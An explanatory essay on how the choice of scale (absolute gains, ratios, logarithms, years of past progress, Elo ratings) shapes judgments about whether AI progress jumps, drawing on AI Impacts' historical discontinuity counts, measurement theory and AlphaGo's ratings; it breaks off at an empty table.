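# How the Choice of Units Shapes Judgments About Whether AI Progress Is Discontinuous

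## Ways of measuring a change, and what a change of scale can alter

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about whether a new system continues a steady trend or breaks with it. Such a break, or *discontinuity*, is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. The question matters to forecasters, who extend past trends into the future, and to anyone preparing for powerful AI, since a sudden jump leaves less time to react than a gradual rise. Often the two sides accept the same data but differ over whether to express the change as a difference, a multiple, a rate of growth, a distance from the human average, or a number of years of ordinary progress. People using different units can reach opposite conclusions even when their arithmetic is correct.

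### One series in every unit

Different measures can give very different answers. In an invented example, a machine completes 10 tasks an hour in year 0. New versions complete 20, 40 and 80 over the next three years, and 400 in year 4.

The *absolute increment* is the new value minus the old value, in the units of the measure. Here it is 320 tasks an hour, compared with 40 the year before. The *ratio* is the new value divided by the old value. Here it is 5, compared with 2 in every earlier year.

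A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially, and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. The slope of that line is the *log-rate*, the growth in the logarithm per unit of time. People who write about AI often give it in *orders of magnitude* (OOM), or factors of ten. The machine had been doubling every year, a gain of 0.30 OOM a year, and in year 4 it gained 0.70 OOM. Its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double at its current log-rate, fell from twelve months to a little over five.

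Another unit is *years of progress*, or how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. The research group AI Impacts used this unit when it searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Under its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group calculates the earlier trend's average rate from its first and last points rather than by fitting a line. It then divides the new gain by that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed. Because of the subtraction, a hundred years of stagnation followed by a hundred years' worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity.

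The recipe's result depends on the shape assumed for the trend. If the trend is linear, the machine had gained 70 tasks an hour in three years, or 23.3 a year. The last step then packs 13.7 years of progress into one year, which puts the machine 12.7 years ahead. If the trend is exponential, at one doubling a year, a factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, and the machine is 1.3 years ahead. Under the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts sets, the same five numbers count as a discontinuity if the trend is linear but fall far short if it is exponential.

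| Unit | Before year 4 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute increment | 10, 20, 40 | 320 |
| Ratio | 2 | 5 |
| Log-rate | 0.30 OOM a year | 0.70 OOM a year |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Years of progress, linear trend | – | 13.7 in one year (12.7 ahead) |
| Years of progress, exponential trend | 1 a year | 2.3 in one year (1.3 ahead) |

The exponential trend fits this series better because it passes through all four early points, whereas a straight line from 10 to 80 gives 33 and 57 for the years when the actual values were 20 and 40. Real data rarely favor one trend so clearly. AI Impacts' researchers chose the trend's shape by judgment, and in ambiguous cases they leaned toward the exponential.

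### Size and surprise

None of these figures shows whether the 400 should have surprised anybody. That depends on how regular the earlier progress was. The *residual z-score* captures it: the distance of a new point from the fitted trend, in standard deviations of the earlier points' scatter around it. The invented series lies exactly on its exponential, so suppose that the real measurements had scattered around that line by 0.25 doublings. The new point is 1.32 doublings above the line, or 5.3 standard deviations. Suppose instead that they had scattered by a full doubling. The point is then only 1.3 standard deviations up, a miss that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. In both cases the machine is 1.3 years ahead. (With four earlier points, the standard deviation is itself a rough guess, so even the 5.3 deserves some suspicion.)

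A jump can also be very surprising but small in years of progress. If a very regular trend, with a scatter of 0.02 doublings, gives 160 for year 4 and the actual value is 170, that value is more than four standard deviations too high but amounts to about one month of extra progress. AI Impacts distinguished a jump's size relative to the usual pace from its surprise relative to the usual noise by labeling some jumps "robust". Its researchers gave that label only to jumps they judged to depart clearly from an established trend. A jump worth many years of progress did not qualify if the trend was sparse or erratic.

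A residual z-score also depends on the choice of scale. The best straight line through the raw numbers 10, 20, 40 and 80 leaves residuals of 7, −6, −9 and 8. Their standard deviation is about 11, which puts the next value, 400, about 28 standard deviations above the line. But the residuals follow a curve rather than varying randomly, so much of the 28 comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend.

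The *population z-score*, which is easily confused with the residual z-score, is the distance from the human average in standard deviations of human ability. If human workers average 60 tasks an hour with a standard deviation of 20, the machine was one standard deviation below the average in year 2, one above in year 3 and 17 above in year 4. The move from −1 to +1 took it past most people, but its residual z-score stayed at zero because it was exactly on its own exponential trend. The 17 also depends on the scale. If the logarithms of human speeds follow a bell curve, and the speeds have the same average and spread as before, the machine is only 6 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, though it outpaces essentially everyone on either scale.

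### What kind of scale a number lies on

Tasks per hour is an easy quantity to work with, because zero means no tasks completed and 40 is twice 20. Many measures of ability lack these properties. The standard vocabulary for the difference comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He wrote after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether human sensation can be measured. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers leave the scale able to serve its purpose.

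An *ordinal scale* shows which of two things is greater but not by how much. Mineral hardness is the classic example, and any relabelling that keeps the order preserves the same information. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in value represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention, so one can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio scale*, such as length or duration, has a true zero, so one can only multiply by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet.

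The rises from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. The same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, and on the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the higher one is less than 4% greater. Increments and standard deviations therefore require at least an interval scale, while ratios, orders of magnitude and doubling times require a ratio scale. Stevens stated that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. By his test, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values.

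*Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) defines a statement as meaningful, in a technical sense, only if its truth does not depend on which permissible scale is used. One of the paper's examples of a statement that fails this test is that a patient's temperature is 2% higher than yesterday. Starting from 37 °C, a 2% rise in Celsius is a 1.4% rise in Fahrenheit and a 0.2% rise in kelvins.

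*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) places a model's leaderboard rank on an ordinal scale, and training time, energy use and parameter count on ratio scales. For an interval scale, it gives the hypothetical example of a capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infers ability from patterns of right and wrong answers. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are hard to classify because the share of questions answered correctly is a ratio measure of correct answers but at best an ordinal measure of the ability behind them.

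A memory experiment that Pedersen and colleagues discuss shows why this matters for claims about speed. Over a longer delay, the recall rate fell by 0.16 among people who had studied a word list thoroughly and by 0.30 among people who had studied it lightly. Recall fell faster in the second group, but their memory may not have faded faster, because a curved relation between memory strength and recall could produce exactly these numbers from equal losses of strength. Similarly, a faster rise in AI scores this year doesn't establish that ability rose faster.

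Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its later users ignored both the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Other critics quote the psychometrician Frederic Lord's line that "the numbers don't know where they came from" to argue that one may average anything. Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" statistics on ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Most of this dispute concerns which calculations an analyst may run. The problem with trends is narrower and harder to escape. If two scales are equally justified and progress sped up on only one of them, anyone who reports a speed-up should give a reason for choosing that scale.

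Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied plausible order-preserving transformations to American children's reading scores from two surveys. The transformations reversed the apparent growth of the Black-white gap over the early school years in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

### A scale that straightens any rising series

A rescaling that only has to preserve order can remove every bend and jump from a series in which each value is higher than the last. It does this by replacing each value with the date at which the series reached it. In the invented series, 10 becomes 0, 20 becomes 1, 40 becomes 2, 80 becomes 3 and 400 becomes 4, with the values in between filled in by any increasing rule. The order is unchanged, but progress is now one unit every year, including year 4, when the original series jumped from 80 to 400.

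A change of scale that preserves order can also create a jump. Suppose a machine's values double each year: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160. Adding 1,000 to every value above 50 keeps them in the same order, but the series becomes 10, 20, 40, 1,080, 1,160, with a large jump in year 3.

So a straight line on *some* scale is not evidence of steady progress, nor is a jump on some scale evidence of a break. A scale deserves some trust when people have a reason for using it that does not depend on the disputed point. In the invented case, the data already formed a straight line on the logarithmic scale before the disputed point arrived, which implied a forecast of 160 for year 4. The scale of dates implied no forecast until the 400 was known.

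The Effective Altruism Forum post *continuity assumptions* distinguishes a true step function, which jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, from a very steep curve that looks like a step from a distance. Some continuous, order-preserving rescalings can flatten the steep curve, but none can close the gap in a true step. One reading a year is too few to tell the two apart.

### Slopes on either side of a bend

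Something does survive if the series bends without leaping. Suppose that a quantity *y* grows at one speed up to a certain date and at another speed from then on, with no step in its level. Apply any smooth increasing function *g*. By the chain rule of calculus, the new slope is *g′(y)* times the old slope. Just before and just after the bend, *y* has the same value, so the factor *g′(y)* is the same on both sides and cancels out of the ratio. (The factor must not be zero there.)

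Suppose a machine's speed rises by 10 tasks an hour each year until it reaches 100 tasks an hour, and by 20 each year afterwards. The slope doubles at that point. On a logarithmic scale it also doubles, from 10% a year to 20%. If the values are squared, the slope goes from 2,000 to 4,000. Every smooth scale gives the same factor of 2.

The machine went from 50 to 100 in the five years before the bend and from 100 to 200 in the five years after it. Between these two periods, the average speed doubled in raw units and quadrupled in squares, but did not change in logarithms, because the value doubled once in each period. In logarithms, a one-year window on each side gives a ratio of 1.73, and a one-month window gives 1.98, close to the ratio of 2 at the bend itself. But a one-month window is of little use when the data consist of a few AI models a year and each measurement is noisy. Analysts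 therefore use long windows, so the size of the acceleration they find depends partly on their choice of axis.

The rule also fails when the level jumps. Suppose the machine improves by 10 tasks a year until it reaches 100, jumps to 400, and then improves by 20 a year. After the jump, its progress is twice as fast as before in raw units but half as fast in logarithms, 5% a year against 10%, because the 20 tasks are added to a much larger number. A scale with its own kink exactly at the bend would also break the rule, which is why the function has to be smooth.

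### Matching last year's best, and being a year ahead

A change of scale affects comparisons between two machines less than comparisons with a trend. Suppose a rival firm's machine, released in year 4, completes 80 tasks an hour, matching the leader's best from year 3. Equal values stay equal under any rescaling, so the rival is one year behind on every scale. The lag depends only on the order of the values and their dates.

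Overtaking also survives any order-preserving change of scale, but pulling away may not. The paper *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states the rule for psychological experiments: an order-preserving transformation can make two lines on a graph parallel if they do not cross, but it cannot remove a crossing. If firm A goes from 20 to 80 while firm B goes from 10 to 20, A seems to be pulling away, even on a logarithmic scale. But relabelling 10, 20 and 80 as 0, 1 and 2 makes the gap between the firms constant. If B had instead gone from 10 to 90, no order-preserving relabelling could hide that it had passed A.

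The claim that a model is a year ahead of trend is much weaker than the claim that it matches last year's best, although both count in years. The first compares the model with a value that nobody observed, obtained by extending a line that is straight on one scale only. If the year-4 machine completed 160 tasks an hour instead of 400, it would be exactly on the exponential trend but 2.4 years ahead of the linear one. One can also measure the machine by the time it needs for each task, which fell from 360 seconds to 45 over the first three years, or by 105 seconds a year. The 160-task machine saves another 22.5 seconds, a fifth of a year's usual improvement, so it is 0.8 years late on a linear trend in seconds. On that scale, even the machine that completes 400 tasks an hour is behind schedule. Few people would defend a straight line that is about to pass below zero seconds, but the same line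 would look reasonable for a cost or an error rate that is still far from zero.

Economists face this problem in a method called difference-in-differences. To estimate a policy's effect, they compare a group it affected with one it did not, and assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. If one group would have gone from 10 to 20 and the other from 40 to 50, the assumption holds in raw units but fails in logarithms, because the first doubles and the second grows by a quarter. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out when the assumption holds on every increasing scale. Essentially, the population must divide into a part that received the policy as if at random and a part whose outcomes would not have shifted over time without it, though either part may be the whole population. Using American minimum wages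 as an illustration, they could reject this condition for 2007 to 2015, when it implied a negative number of workers earning between about five and seven dollars an hour, but could not reject it for 2010 to 2015.

The history of AI is an even harder case. There is no second, unaffected history to compare it with, and it has a trend only because the outcomes keep changing. Anyone who reports that a result is ahead of trend therefore has to state the scale on which the trend was a straight line.

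### Three claims under one word

Even when people agree on a scale, they can mean different things by "discontinuous". The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports this confusion in arguments about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. When the post's author asked people what they meant by "slow" or "fast" takeoff, their answers often differed from what he had assumed.

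One claim is that there was a step in level: progress leapt once and then resumed its old pace. Another is that there was an *acceleration*, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Public-health researchers separate these routinely when they study the effect of a new law. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, extend the old trend past the date of the law and treat it as what would have happened otherwise. They then estimate the departure from it with an equation that has a separate term for each kind of change. In its corrected form it reads:

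Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here T is time, T₀ is the date of the law, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ is the step in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. The first printed version had T in place of (T − T₀), and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) issued a corrigendum because readers could misinterpret the terms. For example, if a quantity rises by 1 a month for twelve months and by 3 a month from then on, with no step, the uncorrected formula gives β₂ = −24, which looks like a steep drop.

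Lopez Bernal and colleagues use the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The researchers who studied the ban had assumed in advance that the change would be a step, because evidence suggested that the acute risk from other people's smoke fades quickly. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing between a step and a slope by looking at the outcome, because that makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

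A single new point cannot show whether a jump is a step, an acceleration, or progress arriving early. After reaching 400 tasks an hour in year 4, the invented machine might reach 800 and then 1,600. That would be a step, with the old doubling resumed but permanently 1.3 years ahead. If it reached 2,000 and then 10,000, that would be an acceleration. It might also stay at 400 for a year and then reach 640, where the old exponential trend would have put it, in which case the jump was only progress arriving early. A raw scale can also make a step look very much like an acceleration. After a pure step in logarithms, the lead over the old trend in raw units grows from 240 tasks an hour to 480 and then 960.

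The remaining claim is that AI has crossed a threshold that matters, which can happen without any break in the trend. The forum post *takes on takeoff* points out that smooth changes in computing power or investment can produce sudden jumps in downstream results, such as accuracy on a particular task. Suppose a firm can run its night shift without people once a machine completes 300 tasks an hour. If the hypothetical machine had kept to its old pace, going from 160 tasks an hour in year 4 to 320 in year 5, the night shift would have lost its jobs in year 5 even though the curve was smooth.

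Changing the scale does not affect whether or when a machine crossed the line, because the line is rescaled along with the data. It does affect how early the crossing was relative to the trend. The exponential trend reaches 300 tasks an hour eleven months after the 400-task machine came out, and the linear trend reaches it more than eight years after.

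## Historical technologies: jumps measured in years of past progress

To get a starting estimate of how likely AI progress is to jump, AI Impacts counted how often other technologies have jumped. Evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower that estimate. AI Impacts also wanted to know whether anything predicts where jumps occur. According to the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), advanced AI is more likely to shift power, to come sooner than people predicted and to be dangerous if it arrives through a large discontinuity.

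They collected about ninety suggestions by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a public bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then had to choose what to measure for each suggestion. A new cotton gin, for example, might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of clean cotton or change the number of injuries, and these need not move together. The choice often depended on what data they could find. They did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions. The completed set covers 38 trends in 21 areas, although Grace (2020), one of the researchers, gives 37 at the start of her summary in *Discontinuous progress in history* and 38 at the end.

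### From a record to a number of years

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "moderate" if it was at least ten years and "large" if it was at least a hundred. It measured a jump only where the trend had at least two earlier points, or where it could infer the trend from something closely related.

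*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives suspension bridges as a historical example. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 meters, an average of 3.8 meters a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York added another 503 meters to the record. That increase would have taken 134 years at the earlier rate but came after two, so the bridge was 132 years ahead of the trend.

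Dividing by "the old rate" requires several decisions. The researchers drew a straight line unless the data curved upward. In ambiguous cases they preferred an exponential, which always gives fewer years than a straight line through the same two points. They also chose where each trend began. If a record had barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might measure the rate from 1967 only. When progress sped up, they usually waited for two jumps in a row before starting a new, faster trend at the third point.

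Land speed records show how much these decisions matter. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no jump of more than ten years when it used one straight line for the whole history, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it used several.

The 12-year jump dates from October 5, 1964, when Art Arfons drove a jet-powered car at 434.0 mph, 20.8 mph faster than a record set three days earlier. The record had recently been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and at that pace a gain of 20.8 mph takes about 12 years. At the average pace since 1898, 5.7 mph a year, the same gain takes less than four years. Eight days later Craig Breedlove added 34.7 mph, the 13-year jump. Two days after that he added another 57.6 mph, which would have been a 32-year jump at the old pace. It is not on the list because it followed two jumps in a row and so belonged to a new trend.

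The land speed record shows an acceleration more clearly than a sudden jump. It rose by 1.8 mph a year before the second jet car of 1963–64 and by 164 mph a year from then through 1965. The first jet car, in 1963, was not ahead of the old trend.

The Eiffel Tower was either thousands of years or only decades ahead of past progress, depending on when the trend starts. When completed in 1889, it was 131 meters taller than the Washington Monument, the previous record holder. AI Impacts' list of the tallest structures ever built starts with a height of five meters in 10,000 BC. The average rate since then was 1.4 centimeters a year, which put the tower about 9,400 years ahead of the trend. The researchers also kept a list of the tallest freestanding structures standing at each date. On that list, they measured a trend of 2.2 meters a year from 1874, which put the tower 54 years ahead. They judged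 only the 54-year jump to be "robust". The larger number was based on a period when the record had hardly risen for centuries, so it was little help in predicting what would come next.

### Fifteen events and eighty-eight discontinuities

Ten events produced robust discontinuities of a century or more. Five others produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), a burst of pellets that reached space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Grace counts 48 more events that beat a best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy, short or sparse for this to be remarkable.

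The main page gives much larger totals, 88 discontinuities of which 39 are large, because it counts every trend that an event broke. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt appears three times, once for each of three ways of listing tall structures. The steamship Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight appear twice each, so the ten events account for 14 large robust discontinuities. HMS Warrior also appears twice, so the five smaller events account for six, which makes 20 robust discontinuities. Most of the other 68 come from the 48 less clear events, and a few from events such as the Eiffel Tower that were robust in one trend but not in another. Grace prefers to count events, since anyone can define as many similar trends as they like. She expected corrections to the data, but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

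AI Impacts used a straight line for seven of the ten largest events and an exponential for the other three. The last column of the table shows the result of using the other shape on the same data.

| Event | Old and new record | Shape used | Years ahead | With the other shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | 13 → 62.5 m high | exponential | 8,510 | 36,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | 3,853 → 22,990 tons | exponential | 416 | 1,790 |
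| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 14 → 455 knots | linear | 2,080 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 455 → 35,400 knots | linear | 1,330 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 17 → 42 km altitude | linear | 227 | 60 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 26 → 106 knots | linear | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 564 → 1,067 m span | linear | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 1.85 → 4,500 times TNT, by weight | exponential | 6,800 | 3.8 million |
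| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 288 → 10,000 knots | linear | 524 | 28 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 35 → 93 kelvins | linear | 140 | 33 |

(The telegraph speeds are for a 140-character message. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and the record is for the highest such temperature.)

All ten events are more than ten years ahead of the past trend, whether that trend is a straight line or an exponential. But of the seven that AI Impacts measured against a straight line, five are less than a century ahead of an exponential, and the transatlantic flight is only just more than a century ahead. So the finding that these gains were abrupt is fairly secure, but the claim that a gain exceeded a century of past progress often depends on assuming a straight line.

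Some of the small numbers in the last column are doubtful too. The second telegraph is only 12 years ahead because its exponential trend already includes the jump from ships to the first cable, which implies that speeds were doubling about every three years. The missile's exponential trend is based on the speed of transatlantic aircraft, which roughly doubled between 1937 and 1945, a pace few people would have expected to last.

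The size of the Great Eastern's jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Warship size grew faster than an exponential, along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and the eleven jumps of ten years or more in warship tonnage disappear. The Great Eastern could hardly have been much earlier, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about a decade later. But Grace notes that it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger by many measures.

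Anyone looking back at the whole series can see the hyperbola, but a shipbuilder in 1855 may not have seen it. The researchers disagreed about what they were trying to learn. Korzekwa distinguishes describing how technology progressed from simulating the prediction someone would have made at the time, and a trend chosen for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

### Explosives by weight and by price

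Nuclear weapons are the example people most often give of a technological jump, and AI Impacts measured them in two ways, one of which was explosive power by weight. In its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the trend begins with gunpowder around the year 800, at half the power of the same weight of TNT, and reaches 1.85 times TNT by 1942, doubling about every 600 years. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. It beat the previous record by a factor of about 2,400, or a little over eleven doublings. That gain would have taken 6,800 years on the earlier exponential trend and 3.8 million years on a straight line, so neither trend plausibly leads to Fat Man by 1945.

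The other measure was price. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same explosion cost about $5,600. Building one more Fat Man-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises that figure to $111,000. On these numbers, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives and possibly much more expensive.

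The price evidence is weak. The cost of an extra bomb, "about $25 million", comes from an officer's estimate in an anecdote, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not a finished bomb. The researchers also had no long series of earlier prices, so they could not calculate a discontinuity. Their rough estimate for American weapons planned in 2013 is $400 a ton, which suggests that nuclear explosives eventually became cheap.

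Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, argues that energy per dollar may be a better measure than energy per unit weight if the goal is to blow things up cheaply. She also suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. But anyone defending a city against a single bomber had good reason to care about weight. The better measure depends on the question, and the bomb would have been just as surprising in 1945 even if the price trend had been smooth.

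The jump of some 2,080 years for the first transatlantic telegraph also needs qualifying, because it applies only to short messages. The telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

### Slow trends and fast trends

Converting a jump to years of past progress means dividing it by the earlier rate, so even a small jump can equal many years if the earlier trend was nearly flat. In 1569 the spire of Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then standing, though it was shorter than the all-time record. It was about two meters, or roughly 1%, taller than the previous entry in the list. The average rate since 10,000 BC was so low that those two meters equaled 138 years of progress. The pellets of 1957, measured after a day of travel, multiplied the altitude record by about 645, but rockets had been improving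 so fast that this equaled only 35 years. The cathedral's jump was therefore about four times as large in years, despite being far smaller as a ratio.

When there was no earlier progress, the first increase counts as infinitely many years of past progress. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes these jumps because every measure that starts at zero has one.

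When a trend is fast, by contrast, even a very large improvement may put a technology only a few years ahead. If a quantity doubles every year, a new version has to be about 2,000 times better than last year's to be ten years ahead. A 30-fold improvement in one year would astonish people who work with the technology, but it would be only about four years ahead. A threshold set in calendar years therefore makes jumps easier to find in slow-moving fields, such as medieval cathedral building, than in fast-moving ones.

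### How far the counts carry over

The 38 trends are not a fair sample of technology, because people suggested them for looking abrupt and the researchers favored measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it.

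Even within this sample, large jumps can fairly be called rare or important, depending on the measure. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity. Such jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend, and 1.4% of new data points produced one. Yet they accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

The discontinuities were also spread very unevenly across trends. Sixteen trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less clear ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This fits Grace's suggestion that measures jump more when they are not the main point of the activity. However, product features are also easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find.

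By Grace's quick count, the growth rate of 15 of the trends changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. If this pattern holds up, a discontinuity is a sign that faster progress may follow.

### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

AI Impacts starts its assessment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, from an "extremely low base rate" of large discontinuities. It responds to several arguments for expecting a higher rate for AI and finds none convincing, but it considers the question open.

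Intelligence might rest on one simple idea, so that finding it would bring huge progress in a single step, but AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, mostly without large jumps. Software is also easy to copy, so the first AGI could quickly become millions. But copying can only amplify a jump, not start one, because new software usually replaces slightly worse software that is already on just as many machines. AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop, but strictly speaking that would be an acceleration rather than a discontinuity, and most feedback loops do not run far or fast enough to dominate everything else.

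Another argument for expecting a jump is that AI must reach a minimum level in every skill a job needs before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some of them. A self-driving car that is safe enough for all roads might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that the same should happen whenever one technology replaces another, and since replacement is common and large jumps are rare, the effect must usually be small.

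The group's own cases weaken that last reply. Airplanes improved gradually, but their speed could not count toward the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, which ocean liners did not average until around 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed. The first airplane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles likewise had to be very fast to cross the ocean at all. Four of the ten largest events are Atlantic crossings by cable, airplane or missile. The Atlantic may be a special case, but it shows that steady progress on one measure can produce a large jump on another that people care about.

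The "extremely low" base rate is also questionable. The assessment mentions only about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years, from an unfinished investigation. The completed investigation found fifteen robust events, and Grace wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The thresholds are a more serious difficulty. The investigation would not count a lead of two or three years, which could matter a great deal in AI, where rival firms are often only months apart. Of the 38 trends, only chess ratings and image recognition concern AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. For image recognition, the researchers tested AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and helped start the current era of AI. They compared its error rate, the logarithm of the error rate and the inverse of the error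 rate with a two-year trend, and found no ten-year jump on any of the three measures.

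## Go and chess: rating points, win rates and human standard deviations

The chess ratings in AI Impacts' sample are on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human players. Developers have since used the same scale for Go programs. An Elo rating means something only in comparison with another. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

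E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player has a rating lead of D and an expected score of E, the odds E/(1 − E) equal 10^(D/400). The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
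| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so Elo has no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. Odds do have a true zero, and every 400 points multiplies them by ten, or one order of magnitude. (Item response models use almost the same formula, with a test question in place of the opponent.)

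Suppose a player starts level with a rival, leads by 400 rating points after one year and by 800 after two. Progress is steady in rating points, at 400 a year. It speeds up in odds, which go from 1 to 10 and then to 100, and slows down in expected score, which goes from 50% to 91% and then to 99%.

A steady gain in points can also look like a sudden switch from losing to winning. If a program gains 50 points a year on a human champion, it scores 0.3% against the champion twenty years before drawing level, 5% ten years before, 95% ten years after and 99.7% twenty years after. Someone who counts only wins would see little change before or after the twenty years in which the score rises from 5% to 95%. At 230 points a year, that rise takes just over four years. The switch is even sharper in matches, because a player with a 200-point lead wins 76% of games but 91% of best-of-five matches, if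 there are no draws.

### AlphaGo in points, odds and years

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. The best earlier programs judged a position by playing out thousands of random games from it. AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning.

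Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, report a tournament between AlphaGo and other programs. The strongest rivals, Crazy Stone and Zen, came out at 1,929 and 1,888 points. AlphaGo scored 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 when it ran on many machines at once. On this scale Fan Hui had 2,908, so Crazy Stone could expect to win about one game in 280 against him, and the larger AlphaGo about four in five. The 5–0 result makes the gap look wider than that. AlphaGo and Fan Hui also played five informal games at a faster pace, of which he won two, and 8–2 is what the ratings imply. (The agreement is no independent check, because the researchers used those ten games to place him on the scale.)

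DeepMind then built three stronger versions. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates all three, along with the version that beat Fan Hui.

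Converting their gains into years requires the earlier rate of progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free extra move at the start of the game, and a gap of one amateur rank corresponds to a handicap of about one stone. The DeepMind researchers equate one rank with 230 points, but in their own results GNU Go, an older program ten ranks below Crazy Stone, was 1,498 points behind it, or about 150 points a rank. The table therefore uses both figures. It counts from October 2015 and subtracts the time that had passed since then.

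| Version | Rating | Points above Crazy Stone | Odds against Crazy Stone | Years ahead, at 230 points a year | Years ahead, at 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
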